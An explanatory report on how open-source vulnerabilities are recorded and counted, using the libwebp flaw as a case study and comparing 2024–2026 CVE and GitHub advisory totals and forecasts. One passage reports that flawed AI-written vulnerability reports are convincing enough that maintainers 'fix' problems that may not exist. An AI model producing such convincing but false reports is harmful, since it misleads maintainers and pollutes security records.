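# Open-source vulnerability counts: how to read them and what they mean for securing AI software

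## How a flaw in open-source software becomes a counted record

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and reuse in their own programs. Some of the mistakes in it are vulnerabilities, or flaws for short, which someone could use to break a program's security, for instance to run commands on a computer that is not theirs. When people find and report a flaw, one or more organisations may publish a record of it in a public database, and other people then count the records. The counts have risen steeply in 2026. GitHub, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source code, had issued more than 7,000 vulnerability numbers by early August, and Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a security conference that she believed this was the most any organisation had issued in a year (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The meaning of such a count depends on how flaws get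 into a database and how many records each one produces there.

### Packages and what they carry with them

Programmers share open-source code as packages, each with a name and a version number. They upload the packages to registries, public servers that usually host code for one programming language. Python's registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm. Typing `pip install pillow` downloads Pillow, a Python library for opening and editing images, from PyPI, along with any other packages it needs.

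A dependency is a package that a piece of software needs. It is direct if the programmer asked for it by name and transitive if only another dependency needs it. Both kinds matter for security because a program inherits their flaws. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) cites studies of the npm, Ruby and Java registries in which transitive dependencies substantially increased a program's exposure to known flaws.

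AI systems have many dependencies. A programmer who builds an image classifier in Python might name a dozen packages, including a framework for running neural networks, a library for arithmetic on large arrays, and others for opening image files and answering web requests. Those packages depend on others, which have their own dependencies, so the installed total easily reaches the hundreds. The programmer has never looked at most of this code. The program then loads a pretrained model, which is one or more files containing the weights of a model that someone else trained, often with settings and code attached. These files, too, usually come from a public site.

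A list of installed packages also does not show the libraries bundled inside them. In a report that PyCoder's Weekly circulated, Python's security developer-in-residence described Python as a "glue" language, in which libraries such as numpy and pandas run fast because part of their code is written in C, Fortran, Rust or another faster language. Many package authors compile such code in advance and ship the result inside the package, so a Python package can contain a complete copy of someone else's library, listed only under the package's name.

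### Discovery, private report and fix

In early September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, noticed suspicious behaviour on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil-society organisation in Washington. An attacker had sent the phone a message containing a malicious image, which compromised the phone without its owner touching anything. The flaw was in libwebp, an open-source library that decodes WebP images. A WebP file can contain compression tables that the decoder has to rebuild in memory. According to *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025), libwebp set aside enough memory for any valid table but checked whether a table was valid only after building it. A malformed table could overrun that memory, and a skilled attacker could use the overrun to take control of the program.

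Vulnerability counts leave out flaws that nobody has noticed and flaws that only attackers know about. Even extensive testing can miss a flaw. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds altered files to open-source libraries to see what breaks, missed the libwebp flaw despite having tested that part of the library heavily. According to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, a file had to contain four valid tables of the largest possible size, then a fifth that was wrong in one very specific way, to trigger the flaw. If a single bit was out of place, the decoder rejected the image.

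A well-meaning person who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers privately, so that they can write a fix before attackers learn of it. Apple's security team reported the libwebp flaw to the WebP project on 6 September. The next day, the project's developers posted a proposed fix in their public code, and Apple released its own fix for iPhones. The first numbered release to include the project's fix, libwebp 1.3.2, came out on 13 September.

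At this stage the maintainers decide nearly everything, including whether the report is right, whether the behaviour is a security matter or an ordinary bug, and whether to mention security when they publish the fix. If they ignore the report, the flaw stays in the code and out of the databases, and even a flaw they fix may never be counted if they describe the change as routine. Counts can also include problems that were never dangerous. Ficorilli said that flawed reports written by AI can be so convincing that maintainers find it easier to "fix" the supposed problem than to establish whether it exists. A record may then follow.

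### Getting a number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps the catalogue that most other vulnerability databases build on. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the program, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, oversees it. Each entry in the catalogue, called a CVE record, is public and gives one reported vulnerability a unique number. More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue these records, each for a defined set of products or research. For example, Apple numbers flaws in its own products, and Google's Chrome team numbers flaws in Chrome.

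Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID. That CNA has to decide whether there is a vulnerability, defined as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. General-purpose malicious code does not qualify. If the supplier thinks a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree.

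The CNA also has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. Under the rules, it considers whether developers could fix each problem independently, and it treats conditions that depend on one another as a single vulnerability. For example, if a program writes past the end of its memory only when a number has grown too large to store, the two mistakes count as one vulnerability. Two careful CNAs could still divide the same batch of bugs differently and report different totals for the same software.

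Many flaws never get a CVE number. According to a message about the program's 2024 rules, preserved by The Mail Archive, CNAs decide which flaws to number, though they should number a flaw when it could cause significant harm or when other people need to act on it. If the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached, the finder can request a number directly from MITRE, the CNA of last resort, but this depends on the finder having the patience to do so. In August 2026, CISA told US government agencies that the CVE catalogue is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported.

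By contrast, the libwebp flaw received too many CVE numbers. Apple issued CVE-2023-41064 for ImageIO, the part of its operating systems that decodes images. Google announced its Chrome fix on 11 September, and the Chrome team published CVE-2023-4863 the next day, describing an overflow in WebP "in Google Chrome prior to 116.0.5845.187". Neither description treated libwebp as the flawed product, even though a lot of other software included the library. Help Net Security's *Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild, patch now! (CVE-2023-4863)* (2023) listed Firefox, several Linux distributions, the password manager 1Password, Slack, Signal and Telegram as examples.

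Security specialists objected, and Solar Designer (2023) collected their complaints in *CVE-2023-4863*, a message to a public security mailing list. The analyst Will Dormann wrote, "Surely this isn't how CVE is to be used??" The practical problem was that someone who runs a Python web service and searches the catalogue for flaws in the software it uses has no reason to read a record about a browser.

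On 25 September a third number appeared, CVE-2023-5129. The copy of the record archived by Openwall (2023) lists the issuer as Google LLC, a separate CNA from the Chrome team. This record did name libwebp, from version 0.5.0 up to but not including 1.3.2. Salvatore Bonaccorso, a Debian developer, noticed the overlap and asked both CNAs to sort it out. Google withdrew the new number as a duplicate of CVE-2023-4863, on 27 September according to the security company Snyk (2023). The record filed under Chrome stayed, although its description was worse than the withdrawn one's, and it has since gained a mention of libwebp 1.3.2.

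### Scores, advisories and alerts

A CVE record may contain little more than a sentence, a product name and a few links. Other organisations add to it. The US standards agency NIST, for example, adds a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Alger (2026) reported in *NIST’s New Prioritization Criteria for CVEs, Examined by Experts* that NIST stopped trying to do this for every record in April 2026.

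Three measures of danger commonly accompany a record:

- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a score from 0 to 10 for how severe a flaw would be if someone used it.
- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is an estimate of the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.
- KEV, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, is CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

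CVSS, EPSS and KEV can disagree about the same flaw because they measure different things. The libwebp flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8. An undated page from the aggregator Ecosyste.ms, *libwebp*, gives it an EPSS of 54 percent, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-4863 webp* (2023) gives 94 percent. Google said in its first announcement that an exploit existed, so anyone looking for evidence of past attacks did not need a forecast. The flaw is also in KEV, according to GCVE's copy of the record (2023).

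An advisory tells a Python programmer which package to update by listing the versions a vulnerability affects and the version that fixes it. The GitHub Advisory Database collects advisories for packages in the main registries. An advisory becomes a reviewed advisory once GitHub's curators have checked it and matched it to a named package and version range. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is both a data format built around packages and a public database that gathers advisories in that format from GitHub, the Python and Rust communities, Linux distributors and others.

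According to the timestamps in OSV's *GHSA-j7hp-h8jx-5ppr* (2023), GitHub published its libwebp advisory on 12 September 2023 and reviewed it two days later. By then, its curators had corrected the attribution by filing the flaw under libwebp, while the official record still mentioned only Chrome. If curators do not match a CVE record to the affected package, the record can exist for years without triggering an alert for the people who run the code.

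The alert comes from a scanner, a program that lists the components of a piece of software and compares their names and versions with the advisories. The scanner's maker chooses which databases it uses, and the person who receives the alert decides whether to act. Mandl and Mandl describe how easily the comparison fails. One Java logging library can appear as `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar` on disk, under a longer name in its registry, and under a third name in a product-oriented database such as NVD. If the scanner does not connect the names, it reports nothing. The comparison can also cause false alarms, because Linux distributors often apply a security fix to an older release without adopting the newer version number. A scanner that compares only version numbers then flags software that is already fixed.

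Copies inside packages are even harder to deal with. Pillow's ready-built package files for Python, known as wheels, contained a compiled copy of libwebp. Updating the operating system's copy of the library did not update the one inside Pillow. Aalto Scientific Computing's *libwebp security vulnerability and computational scientists* advised researchers to search their Python environments for the library, and warned that with packages installed through pip "it might not be apparent". Fixing that copy required a new version of Pillow. The project's release note, *10.0.1 (2023-09-15)* (2023), describes updated wheels with libwebp 1.3.2. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), the Python community's advisory of 20 September, lists every version before 10.0.1 as affected.

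The delay was longer for opencv-python, a computer-vision package that contained the same library. The Python community's advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023), is dated 29 September 2023 and lists 4.8.1.78 as the fixed version. GitHub did not review its own advisory until 30 August 2024, according to OSV's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672*. During those eleven months, a scanner that relied only on GitHub's reviewed advisories would probably not have flagged opencv-python, although the flaw was public, had an identifier and had been fixed.

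A product can contain a vulnerable library without giving attackers a way to reach the flaw. A program that includes libwebp but never opens images from untrusted sources is in much less danger than a browser. The CVE Program has begun a pilot that lets suppliers of downstream products add to a record whether a flaw in an upstream component affects their products (*CVE Announce*, 2026).

### One flaw, several records, many packages

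The number of vulnerability records can be very different from the number of flaws. In the libwebp case, for example, the total depends on what is being counted.

| What one counts | Total for the libwebp flaw |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the code | 1 |
| CVE numbers issued | 3 |
| CVE numbers left after the rejection | 2 |
| Packages in GitHub's main advisory | 13 |
| Package-and-version entries in that advisory | 19 |
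| Other identifiers that OSV links to CVE-2023-4863 | 48 |

The flaw still has two CVE numbers because nobody merged Apple's with Google's. Beer, who examined samples of the attack, confirms that they are the same vulnerability. OSV lists different names for one flaw as aliases, but the seven aliases in its *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) do not include Apple's number. Merging aliases is the sensible way to remove duplicates, but anyone who does so will still count this flaw twice if the data include Apple's record.

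The thirteen packages belong to five registries and include Pillow, the application framework Electron on npm, and several Rust and .NET libraries. The advisory does not list libwebp, which contained the flaw, because libwebp is a C library and C has no registry of this kind. It lists the packages that wrap or contain libwebp instead. There are nineteen entries because some packages had several version lines. Electron alone needed five fixes, one for each line its developers still maintained.

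Advisories for single packages add more records. GitHub issued a separate advisory for Pillow in October 2023 and later withdrew it as a duplicate, according to GitLab's *GHSA-56pw-mpj4-fxww* (2023). GitHub kept separate advisories for opencv-python and for imagecodecs, another Python image package (OSV's *GHSA-94vc-p8w7-5p49*, 2023, preserves the imagecodecs advisory). Even within one database, then, some affected packages share an advisory and others have their own, for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

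Python's database has two Pillow advisories for this one flaw. The first is the September 2023 notice, which still gives the rejected CVE-2023-5129 as the current number. The second, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1794* (2026), appeared on 7 July 2026, almost three years after Pillow's developers fixed the problem. A count of Python advisories by publication date would include the second one as a new vulnerability in 2026.

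The right unit to count depends on the question. To learn whether programmers are making more mistakes, or whether researchers are finding more of them, one would want to count flaws, which no database does directly. Records are the natural measure of the work CNAs and curators do. People who run software need counts of packages and versions, since those are what they can update.

Even the package count leaves out some of the software at risk. Ecosyste.ms' *Bundled libwebp in Pillow vulnerable* lists 4,378 packages that depend on Pillow, which people were downloading about 104 million times a month. Those packages get no advisory of their own and mostly do not need one, because updating Pillow repairs them. But packages with their own copy of libwebp need a separate fix. Safety's *Libwebp*, from the security company Safety, listed ten Python packages that carried the flawed library and had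 no fix, including pycolmap, which reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, and several tools that enlarge images with neural networks. None of the ten is in GitHub's list of thirteen.

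## Choosing a source and building the count

Anyone who counts vulnerabilities by year has to choose a database, a unit and a date, and decide how to treat withdrawn records and unfinished months. If severity matters, they also have to choose whose scores to use. Most published totals for the same period differ by only a few percent, but growth rates and severity shares can differ much more.

### Database and unit

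The CVE Program publishes its whole catalogue as a set of files called cvelistV5. This is the best starting point for counting vulnerabilities across all software, because databases that build on the catalogue can fall behind it. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found CVE records for open-source flaws that were missing from NVD, mostly because of bottlenecks in the life cycle of a record. When the researchers told MITRE, 12 of the missing records went into NVD immediately.

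For open-source packages, the GitHub Advisory Database is a better source, but a count of flaws should include only its reviewed advisories. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* describes a study of 288,604 GitHub advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which 23,563, or about 8 percent, had completed GitHub's review. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, curators have already looked at most of the advisories labeled unreviewed and found that they do not affect any package in a registry the database covers. The count should also leave out GitHub's malware advisories, which warn of packages that someone wrote or altered to do harm. In 2025 GitHub published 7,197 malware advisories and 4,101 reviewed advisories.

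Counts that cover all software usually use CVE records, although some records do not describe a real vulnerability. The team that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became a CNA in February 2024 and assigns CVE numbers to a great many bug fixes, reasoning that "any bug could be a security bug". jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) points out that the team knows some of its records will not be vulnerabilities, and ranks it as the third-largest issuer of 2025. Calculating the total with and without the kernel's records shows whether a conclusion depends on that policy.

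CVE records issued by GitHub are also a poor measure of flaws in packages. Any maintainer with a project on GitHub can request a CVE number, whether or not they publish a package. Of the 2,903 records that GitHub issued in 2025, 1,480 concerned software outside the registries that its advisory database covers. The rest overlap with the reviewed advisories, so adding the two counts would count many flaws twice.

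### Dates, withdrawn records and unfinished months

Analysts usually date a record by the day it entered the database, which can be years after someone found the flaw, as with Python's second Pillow advisory. The year in a CVE number is also unreliable, because a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may reserve a number in one year and publish the record in the next.

Publication dates also follow office routines. The security researcher Jerry Gamblin examined the records from January to April 2026 and found that 42.8 percent came out on a Tuesday or Wednesday and only 8.1 percent at weekends (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). On 25 March, when Apple, the Linux kernel team and Patchstack, a company that catalogues flaws in WordPress plugins, all published batches, the catalogue gained 619 records, far more than usual. Monthly totals smooth out most of this variation.

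CNAs sometimes reject a record after publishing it, as Google did with its duplicate for libwebp. A count of valid records should leave these out, so the total for a past month can shrink. Gamblin counted 20,293 records for January to April 2026 when he analysed cvelistV5 in early May. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same files and also counts by publication date. Its table of 5 December lists 20,264 records for those months, with each month slightly lower than in Gamblin's count. CNAs probably rejected the missing 29 records in between. GitHub withdraws advisories in the same way, and had withdrawn 522 by the end of 2025. Anyone publishing a total should give the date they downloaded the data.

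Unfinished months cause larger errors. Epoch AI's table has 3,291 records for December 2026, but they cover only Tuesday 1 to Saturday 5 December. On a chart, this would look like a fall of four-fifths from November. Scaling the count up to 31 days gives about 20,400, which is probably too high because the five days included only one weekend day. The writer Dror Poleg leaves the current month out of his chart of large vendors' flaws (Poleg, 2026, *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, compares an unfinished year only with earlier years at the same point.

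### Whose severity score

A record can have different CVSS scores from the CNA that issued it, from NVD, and from third parties that the CVE Program authorises to add data. Epoch AI uses the CNA's score if there is one and a third-party score if not. If a record has scores from several versions of CVSS, Epoch AI uses the one from the newest version. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical.

About 6 percent of the records from 2024 onwards have no usable score, a much lower proportion than before. In Epoch AI's table, 802 of 2,658 records had no score in December 2023, but only 6 of 2,582 had none in January 2024. The drop was so sudden that third parties most likely began scoring records that CNAs had left blank. A chart of critical flaws that starts before 2024 will therefore show some growth only because more records were scored.

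### The totals

Adding up Epoch AI's months gives these totals:

| Period | CVE records | Rated critical | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,718 | 3,759 | 9.5% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 3,986 | 8.3% |
| January to November 2025 | 42,369 | 3,568 | 8.4% |
| January to November 2026 | 106,057 | 11,346 | 10.7% |

The catalogue grew by 20 percent from 2024 to 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, it gained two and a half times as many records as in the same months of 2025.

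Most of that growth came in the second half of 2026. January had 4,275 records, hardly more than the 4,249 of January 2025. The total for the first half of the year was 48 percent higher than a year earlier. *Don't swing at everything* (2026), from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, gave almost the same figure, 49 percent, and noted that a "hockey-stick moment" had not yet arrived. The sharp rise came from July to November, when the catalogue gained 71,154 records, nearly four times the 18,779 gained in the same months of 2025.

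November 2026 was the largest month so far, with 17,223 records. That is 5.7 times the 3,009 records in November 2025, but that month was unusually low. October 2026, at four times the October 2025 total, is a fairer guide to the pace of growth. The fastest growth may also be over, at least for now, since the monthly total rose by more than 2,000 records in each of August, September and October but by only 222 in November.

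### How much the counters disagree

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for the year. The next morning CVE.ICU, a website of CVE statistics, showed 97,664. Cornelißen (2026) reported both figures in *100.000 CVEs* and thought the difference did not affect the overall picture. Timing cannot explain the gap, since the later count is smaller. The gap is 2,558 records, or 2.6 percent, which is four or five days' worth at November's rate. It makes little difference when comparing years, but it matters for identifying the day the total passed 100,000.

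Counts taken from NVD also tend to be somewhat higher than Epoch AI's. The software company DefectDojo pulled the figures for *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) from NVD on 25 October. Its totals are higher than Epoch AI's by 2.5 percent for 2024 and 1 percent for September 2026. One possible reason is that NVD's query service returns rejected records unless the user excludes them. For 2025, sources give at least three different totals. Quinn's *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (2026) gives more than 49,100, CVE.ICU has 48,150, and Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 47,801.

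Google's figures differ more seriously from the others. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google's count doubled over those months, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled. Google's was higher in January and lower in August, so no fixed correction would reconcile the two series. Google's group is presumably counting something other than CVE records by publication date.

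| Period | Epoch AI | Another count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,718 | 40,704 (DefectDojo, from NVD) |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 48,150 (CVE.ICU) |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 5,045 (Google) |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 10,740 (Google) |
| January to August 2026 | 56,911 | 57,883 (Zero Day Clock) |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 15,074 (DefectDojo, from NVD) |

The choice of CNAs can affect measured growth even more. Poleg counts only records that twenty large vendors and open-source projects, among them Microsoft, Google and Linux, issued and rated high or critical themselves. These rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026, or 5.5 times. Across all CNAs, high and critical records rose from 1,667 to 5,421, or 3.3 times. Both results can be right, but Poleg's covers large suppliers and is weak evidence about the small projects that issue CVE records through GitHub or VulnCheck.

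### Did the critical share halve?

Some analysts say the share of serious vulnerabilities is falling as new records surge, but the trend differs between data sources. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, reports that the critical share fell from about 13 percent in 2024 to 7 percent in 2025, and describes it as "trending lower" in 2026. Its figures come from an analysis of NVD data by Zafran, another security company. In Epoch AI's table, which relies mainly on the CNAs' own scores, the critical share fell from 9.5 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in 2025, then rose to 10.7 percent in 2026. The table has 3,986 critical records for 2025, and The Stack reports that Gamblin found 3,984.

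According to Poleg, NVD rates roughly the same number of records each month no matter how many the CNAs publish, so any trend based on its ratings looks flatter than it should. If the number of critical ratings stayed fixed while the total number of records grew, the critical share would fall even if the flaws were just as severe as before.

By rough arithmetic, fixed capacity explains a little over a third of the fall in the critical share from 13 percent in 2024 to 7 percent in 2025. Thirteen percent of about 40,000 records in 2024 is 5,200 critical ones. If NVD had given the same number of critical ratings in 2025, when Trend Micro's total was 48,185 records, the share would have fallen to 10.8 percent. Zafran's 7 percent works out to only about 3,400. To account for the rest of the fall, NVD must have given about a third fewer critical ratings than in 2024, either because it rated fewer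 records or because it rated a different mix.

Trend Micro also says that NVD fully analysed only about 13,500 of 2025's records, or 28 percent. If all 3,400 critical ratings came from that group, a quarter of its records were critical, which is a high share unless NVD deliberately analysed the worst flaws first. Zafran may instead have divided by the number of records that NVD had scored. In that case, NVD's limited capacity could not by itself explain the fall, which would be due entirely to which records NVD scored or how it scored them. Trend Micro does not give the denominator, so it is unclear which calculation Zafran used.

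Either way, the halving is weak evidence that flaws became milder. The CNAs' scores show a much smaller dip in 2025, and 9.6 percent of GitHub's reviewed advisories for that year were critical, which is close to the CNAs' share. NVD's scores are an even worse basis for a 2026 trend, because NIST stopped trying to enrich every record in April. The CNAs' scores are also flawed, because suppliers rate their own products and the mix of issuers changes from month to month. In 2026 the critical share in Epoch AI's table was 9.8 percent in January, 14.8 percent in August and 8.4 percent in November, so comparing single months could show a rise or a fall depending on the months chosen.

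### The open-source series

All the totals so far cover commercial programs, phones and routers as well as open-source packages. GitHub's reviewed advisories are the closest thing to a separate open-source series. GitHub reviewed 5,235 advisories in 2024 and 4,101 in 2025, a fall of 22 percent in a year when the CVE catalogue grew by 20 percent. The total fell because GitHub had fewer old flaws left to add, while reviews of newly reported flaws rose by 19 percent.

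The advisories of 2025 are spread over several programming languages:

| Registry or language | Share of 2025 reviewed advisories | Share of the whole database |
|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| Composer (PHP) | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Go | 17.3% | 10.9% |
| pip (Python) | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Rust | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| All others | 4.7% | 7.1% |

Python, the main language for building AI systems, accounts for about 700 of the year's advisories. Go's share is unusually high, largely because GitHub's curators went back over Go packages whose coverage had been incomplete. Differences between languages in this table therefore partly reflect where the curators looked, so the table is not a ranking of how safe the languages are.

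In May 2026 GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, a record for one month and more than a third of the total for all of 2025. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) calls this more than five times the typical monthly output and puts the monthly figure two years earlier at about 270. GitHub's yearly figures give a higher baseline, averaging 436 advisories a month in 2024 and 342 in 2025. Those totals include older flaws that curators were adding. Newly reported flaws alone averaged about 260 a month in 2024 and 310 in 2025, so the "more than five times" comparison probably leaves the older flaws out of its baseline. Measured against everything GitHub reviewed in 2025, May's output was about 4.6 times the monthly average.

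Activity at the earlier stages rose even faster between January and May:

- Private vulnerability reports, which researchers send to a project's maintainers through GitHub, went from about 550 a week to more than 3,000 a week for most of May.
- Repository advisories, which maintainers write about their own projects, went from about 650 a week to more than 5,000.
- Requests to GitHub for CVE numbers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier.

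These figures describe successive stages of one process, and many reports drop out along the way. A private report is only someone's claim that a flaw exists. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, says that Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, closes around 95 percent of the reports it receives. By contrast, GitHub grants between 91 and 94 percent of requests for CVE numbers, and that rate held steady through the surge. Lodash is one project and may be unusual, but its closure rate is a good reason not to treat a fivefold rise in private reports as a fivefold rise in flaws.

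The count of reviewed advisories has the opposite weakness, because it cannot grow faster than GitHub's curators can work. GitHub had not consistently met its own publishing targets since mid-April. Reviews took about a week at first, and later a meaningful share took several weeks. Some advisories arrived without a version range or the name of the package's registry, so a curator had to work out the missing details from the project's history. May's count of 1,560 therefore probably understates how many package flaws were waiting for review that month, and a later rise could come from GitHub clearing its backlog.

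GitHub issued 4,313 CVE records from January to April 2026, by Gamblin's count, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. By early August it had issued at least 7,000, well over twice its total for all of 2025. At the end of November, Evans (2026) wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using private reports "at record scale".

The series for private reports has a break in October, when GitHub began to limit how many new reports one account can file in a day, both to a single project and across the whole site (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*). GitHub has not published the limits, and maintainers can set their own or exempt people they trust. Individual projects are changing their rules too. Since 26 October, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has asked people to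 report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Cornelißen notes that over 90 percent of curl's submissions in recent years fell below high severity. These rules alone could cause a drop in private reports after September.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, forecasts each year's CVE total. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the February forecast as a median of 59,427, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, about half to double the median. FIRST said 70,000 to 100,000 records were "entirely possible". The same method missed the 2025 total by only 7.48 percent, but 2025 was a year of steady growth.

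In June FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). DefectDojo found that the total passed this in mid-September, and Epoch AI's monthly figures are consistent with that date. By the end of November the total was 78 percent above the February median and 61 percent above the June estimate. A security team that planned for February's wide range would have been better prepared than one that planned for June's single number. In late September CISA cited experts who expected 96,000 records by the end of the year, but CVE.ICU's count had passed that by 14 November.

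The year will probably end above the top of FIRST's February interval. On Epoch AI's count, the total will stay inside the interval only if December has no more than 11,616 records. The table already had 3,291 by 5 December, which leaves about 320 a day for the rest of the month. November averaged 574 a day. A model fitted to past publication gave little warning of a change this large, though one miss does not show that the model is bad, because a 90 percent interval should miss about one year in ten.

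Gamblin's page gives a much lower number for the February forecast, 43,757. This is the sum of the twelve monthly values listed under "Feb forecast", from 3,338 for January to 3,876 for December. FIRST's yearly median was 59,427, the figure SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) also reported in February. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) describes the June revision as a rise from 59,427 to about 66,000. Monthly medians need not add up to a yearly median, but that probably does not explain a gap of more than 15,000. The monthly values more likely come from a separate model, and a cautious one, since they add up to less than the actual total for 2025.

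How far early 2026 exceeded expectations depends on the forecast. Gamblin wrote in May that publications were running 46 percent above forecast. Scaling his monthly pattern up to FIRST's headline forecast of 59,427 for the year gives about 18,800 for January to April. The actual count of 20,293 was only 8 percent higher.

Gamblin also made a new forecast by fitting a model to daily counts up to the end of April. It predicted 65,632 records for the year, close to FIRST's June figure, with 5,593 in November. The actual November total was three times that. Gamblin had warned that the model assumed spring's publishing habits would continue, but the risk he described was a lower total if GitHub and VulnCheck slowed down.

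## Separating changes in record-keeping from new findings

The number of published records can rise because people are finding more flaws, or because an organisation has hired curators, loosened a rule or worked through a pile of old cases. Four checks, made in this order, help to tell these causes apart:

1. Split the change by issuing organisation. Every record in cvelistV5 names the CNA that issued it.
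2. For each organisation whose numbers moved, split the records by the age of the flaw. Adding records now for vulnerabilities that people already knew about is called backfill.
3. Find out whether the organisation changed its rules, staff or working methods at about the time its numbers moved.
4. Treat what is left as new findings.

Splitting the counts by CNA comes first because it is easy and CNAs differ so much. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to the output of each of the 100 most prolific CNAs and found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. The others held steady or slowed down, so an explanation that applies to every CNA is unlikely to be right.

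### Gains and losses by organisation

Gamblin compared the records that each large CNA published from January to April 2026 with those from the same months of 2025:

| Issuing organisation | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
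| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub alone accounts for more than half of the catalogue's growth over the period. Gamblin says that GitHub and VulnCheck almost entirely explain why the total was 6,420 records above the February forecast. But their combined gain of 4,339 records is only about two-thirds of that excess, and it is measured against 2025 rather than the forecast.

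The losses matter because some records have moved from one issuer to another, which adds to one organisation's growth without adding to the total. Gamblin attributes the decline at MITRE, the CNA of last resort, to the more than 400 CNAs that now assign numbers to flaws in their own products. But even if all 530 of the records MITRE lost had gone to GitHub, they would make up only 15 percent of GitHub's gain.

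VulnCheck also assigns CVE numbers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed. Empirical Security found that VulnCheck's output had been accelerating since it began publishing, as expected of a new operation that is still expanding. But *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), written by a VulnCheck researcher, reports that the company's reporting service received a flood of submissions in early 2026, mostly poor at first and noticeably better later. Some of the 811 extra records are therefore probably new findings.

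Gooding (2025), in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, attributed a temporary slowdown at Patchstack in late 2025 to an internal migration. This helps explain why the November 2025 count was so low, and why comparisons with it exaggerate growth. If that count had matched November 2024's, the total for November 2026 would have been about 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, not 5.7 times.

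### Old flaws and GitHub's fall in 2025

GitHub's reviewed advisories all come from one organisation, so the first check has nothing to split, and the age of the flaws explains the change. GitHub reports separately on advisories that came from its feeds of newly reported vulnerabilities and those that came from campaigns to add older ones:

| Year of review | Newly reported | Backfill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
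| 2021 | 1,419 | 1,412 | 2,831 |
| 2022 | 2,731 | 1,848 | 4,579 |
| 2023 | 3,065 | 1,792 | 4,857 |
| 2024 | 3,142 | 2,093 | 5,235 |
| 2025 | 3,734 | 367 | 4,101 |

The total fell by 1,134 in 2025, to its lowest level since 2021, because backfill fell by 1,726. Newly reported vulnerabilities rose by 592, so the lower total is not evidence that open-source software became safer or that researchers lost interest in it.

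Backfill fell from 40 percent of the reviews in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025, as GitHub ran out of old flaws to add. The earlier totals were therefore a poor guide to new flaws. From 2023 to 2024, for example, the total grew by 378, but 301 of those were backfill.

A vulnerability is "newly reported" when it reaches GitHub, which may be long after a programmer introduced it or a researcher first noticed it. The number of vulnerabilities in that column rose 19 percent, roughly keeping pace with the CVE catalogue, which grew 20 percent in the same year.

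### The Linux kernel's rule

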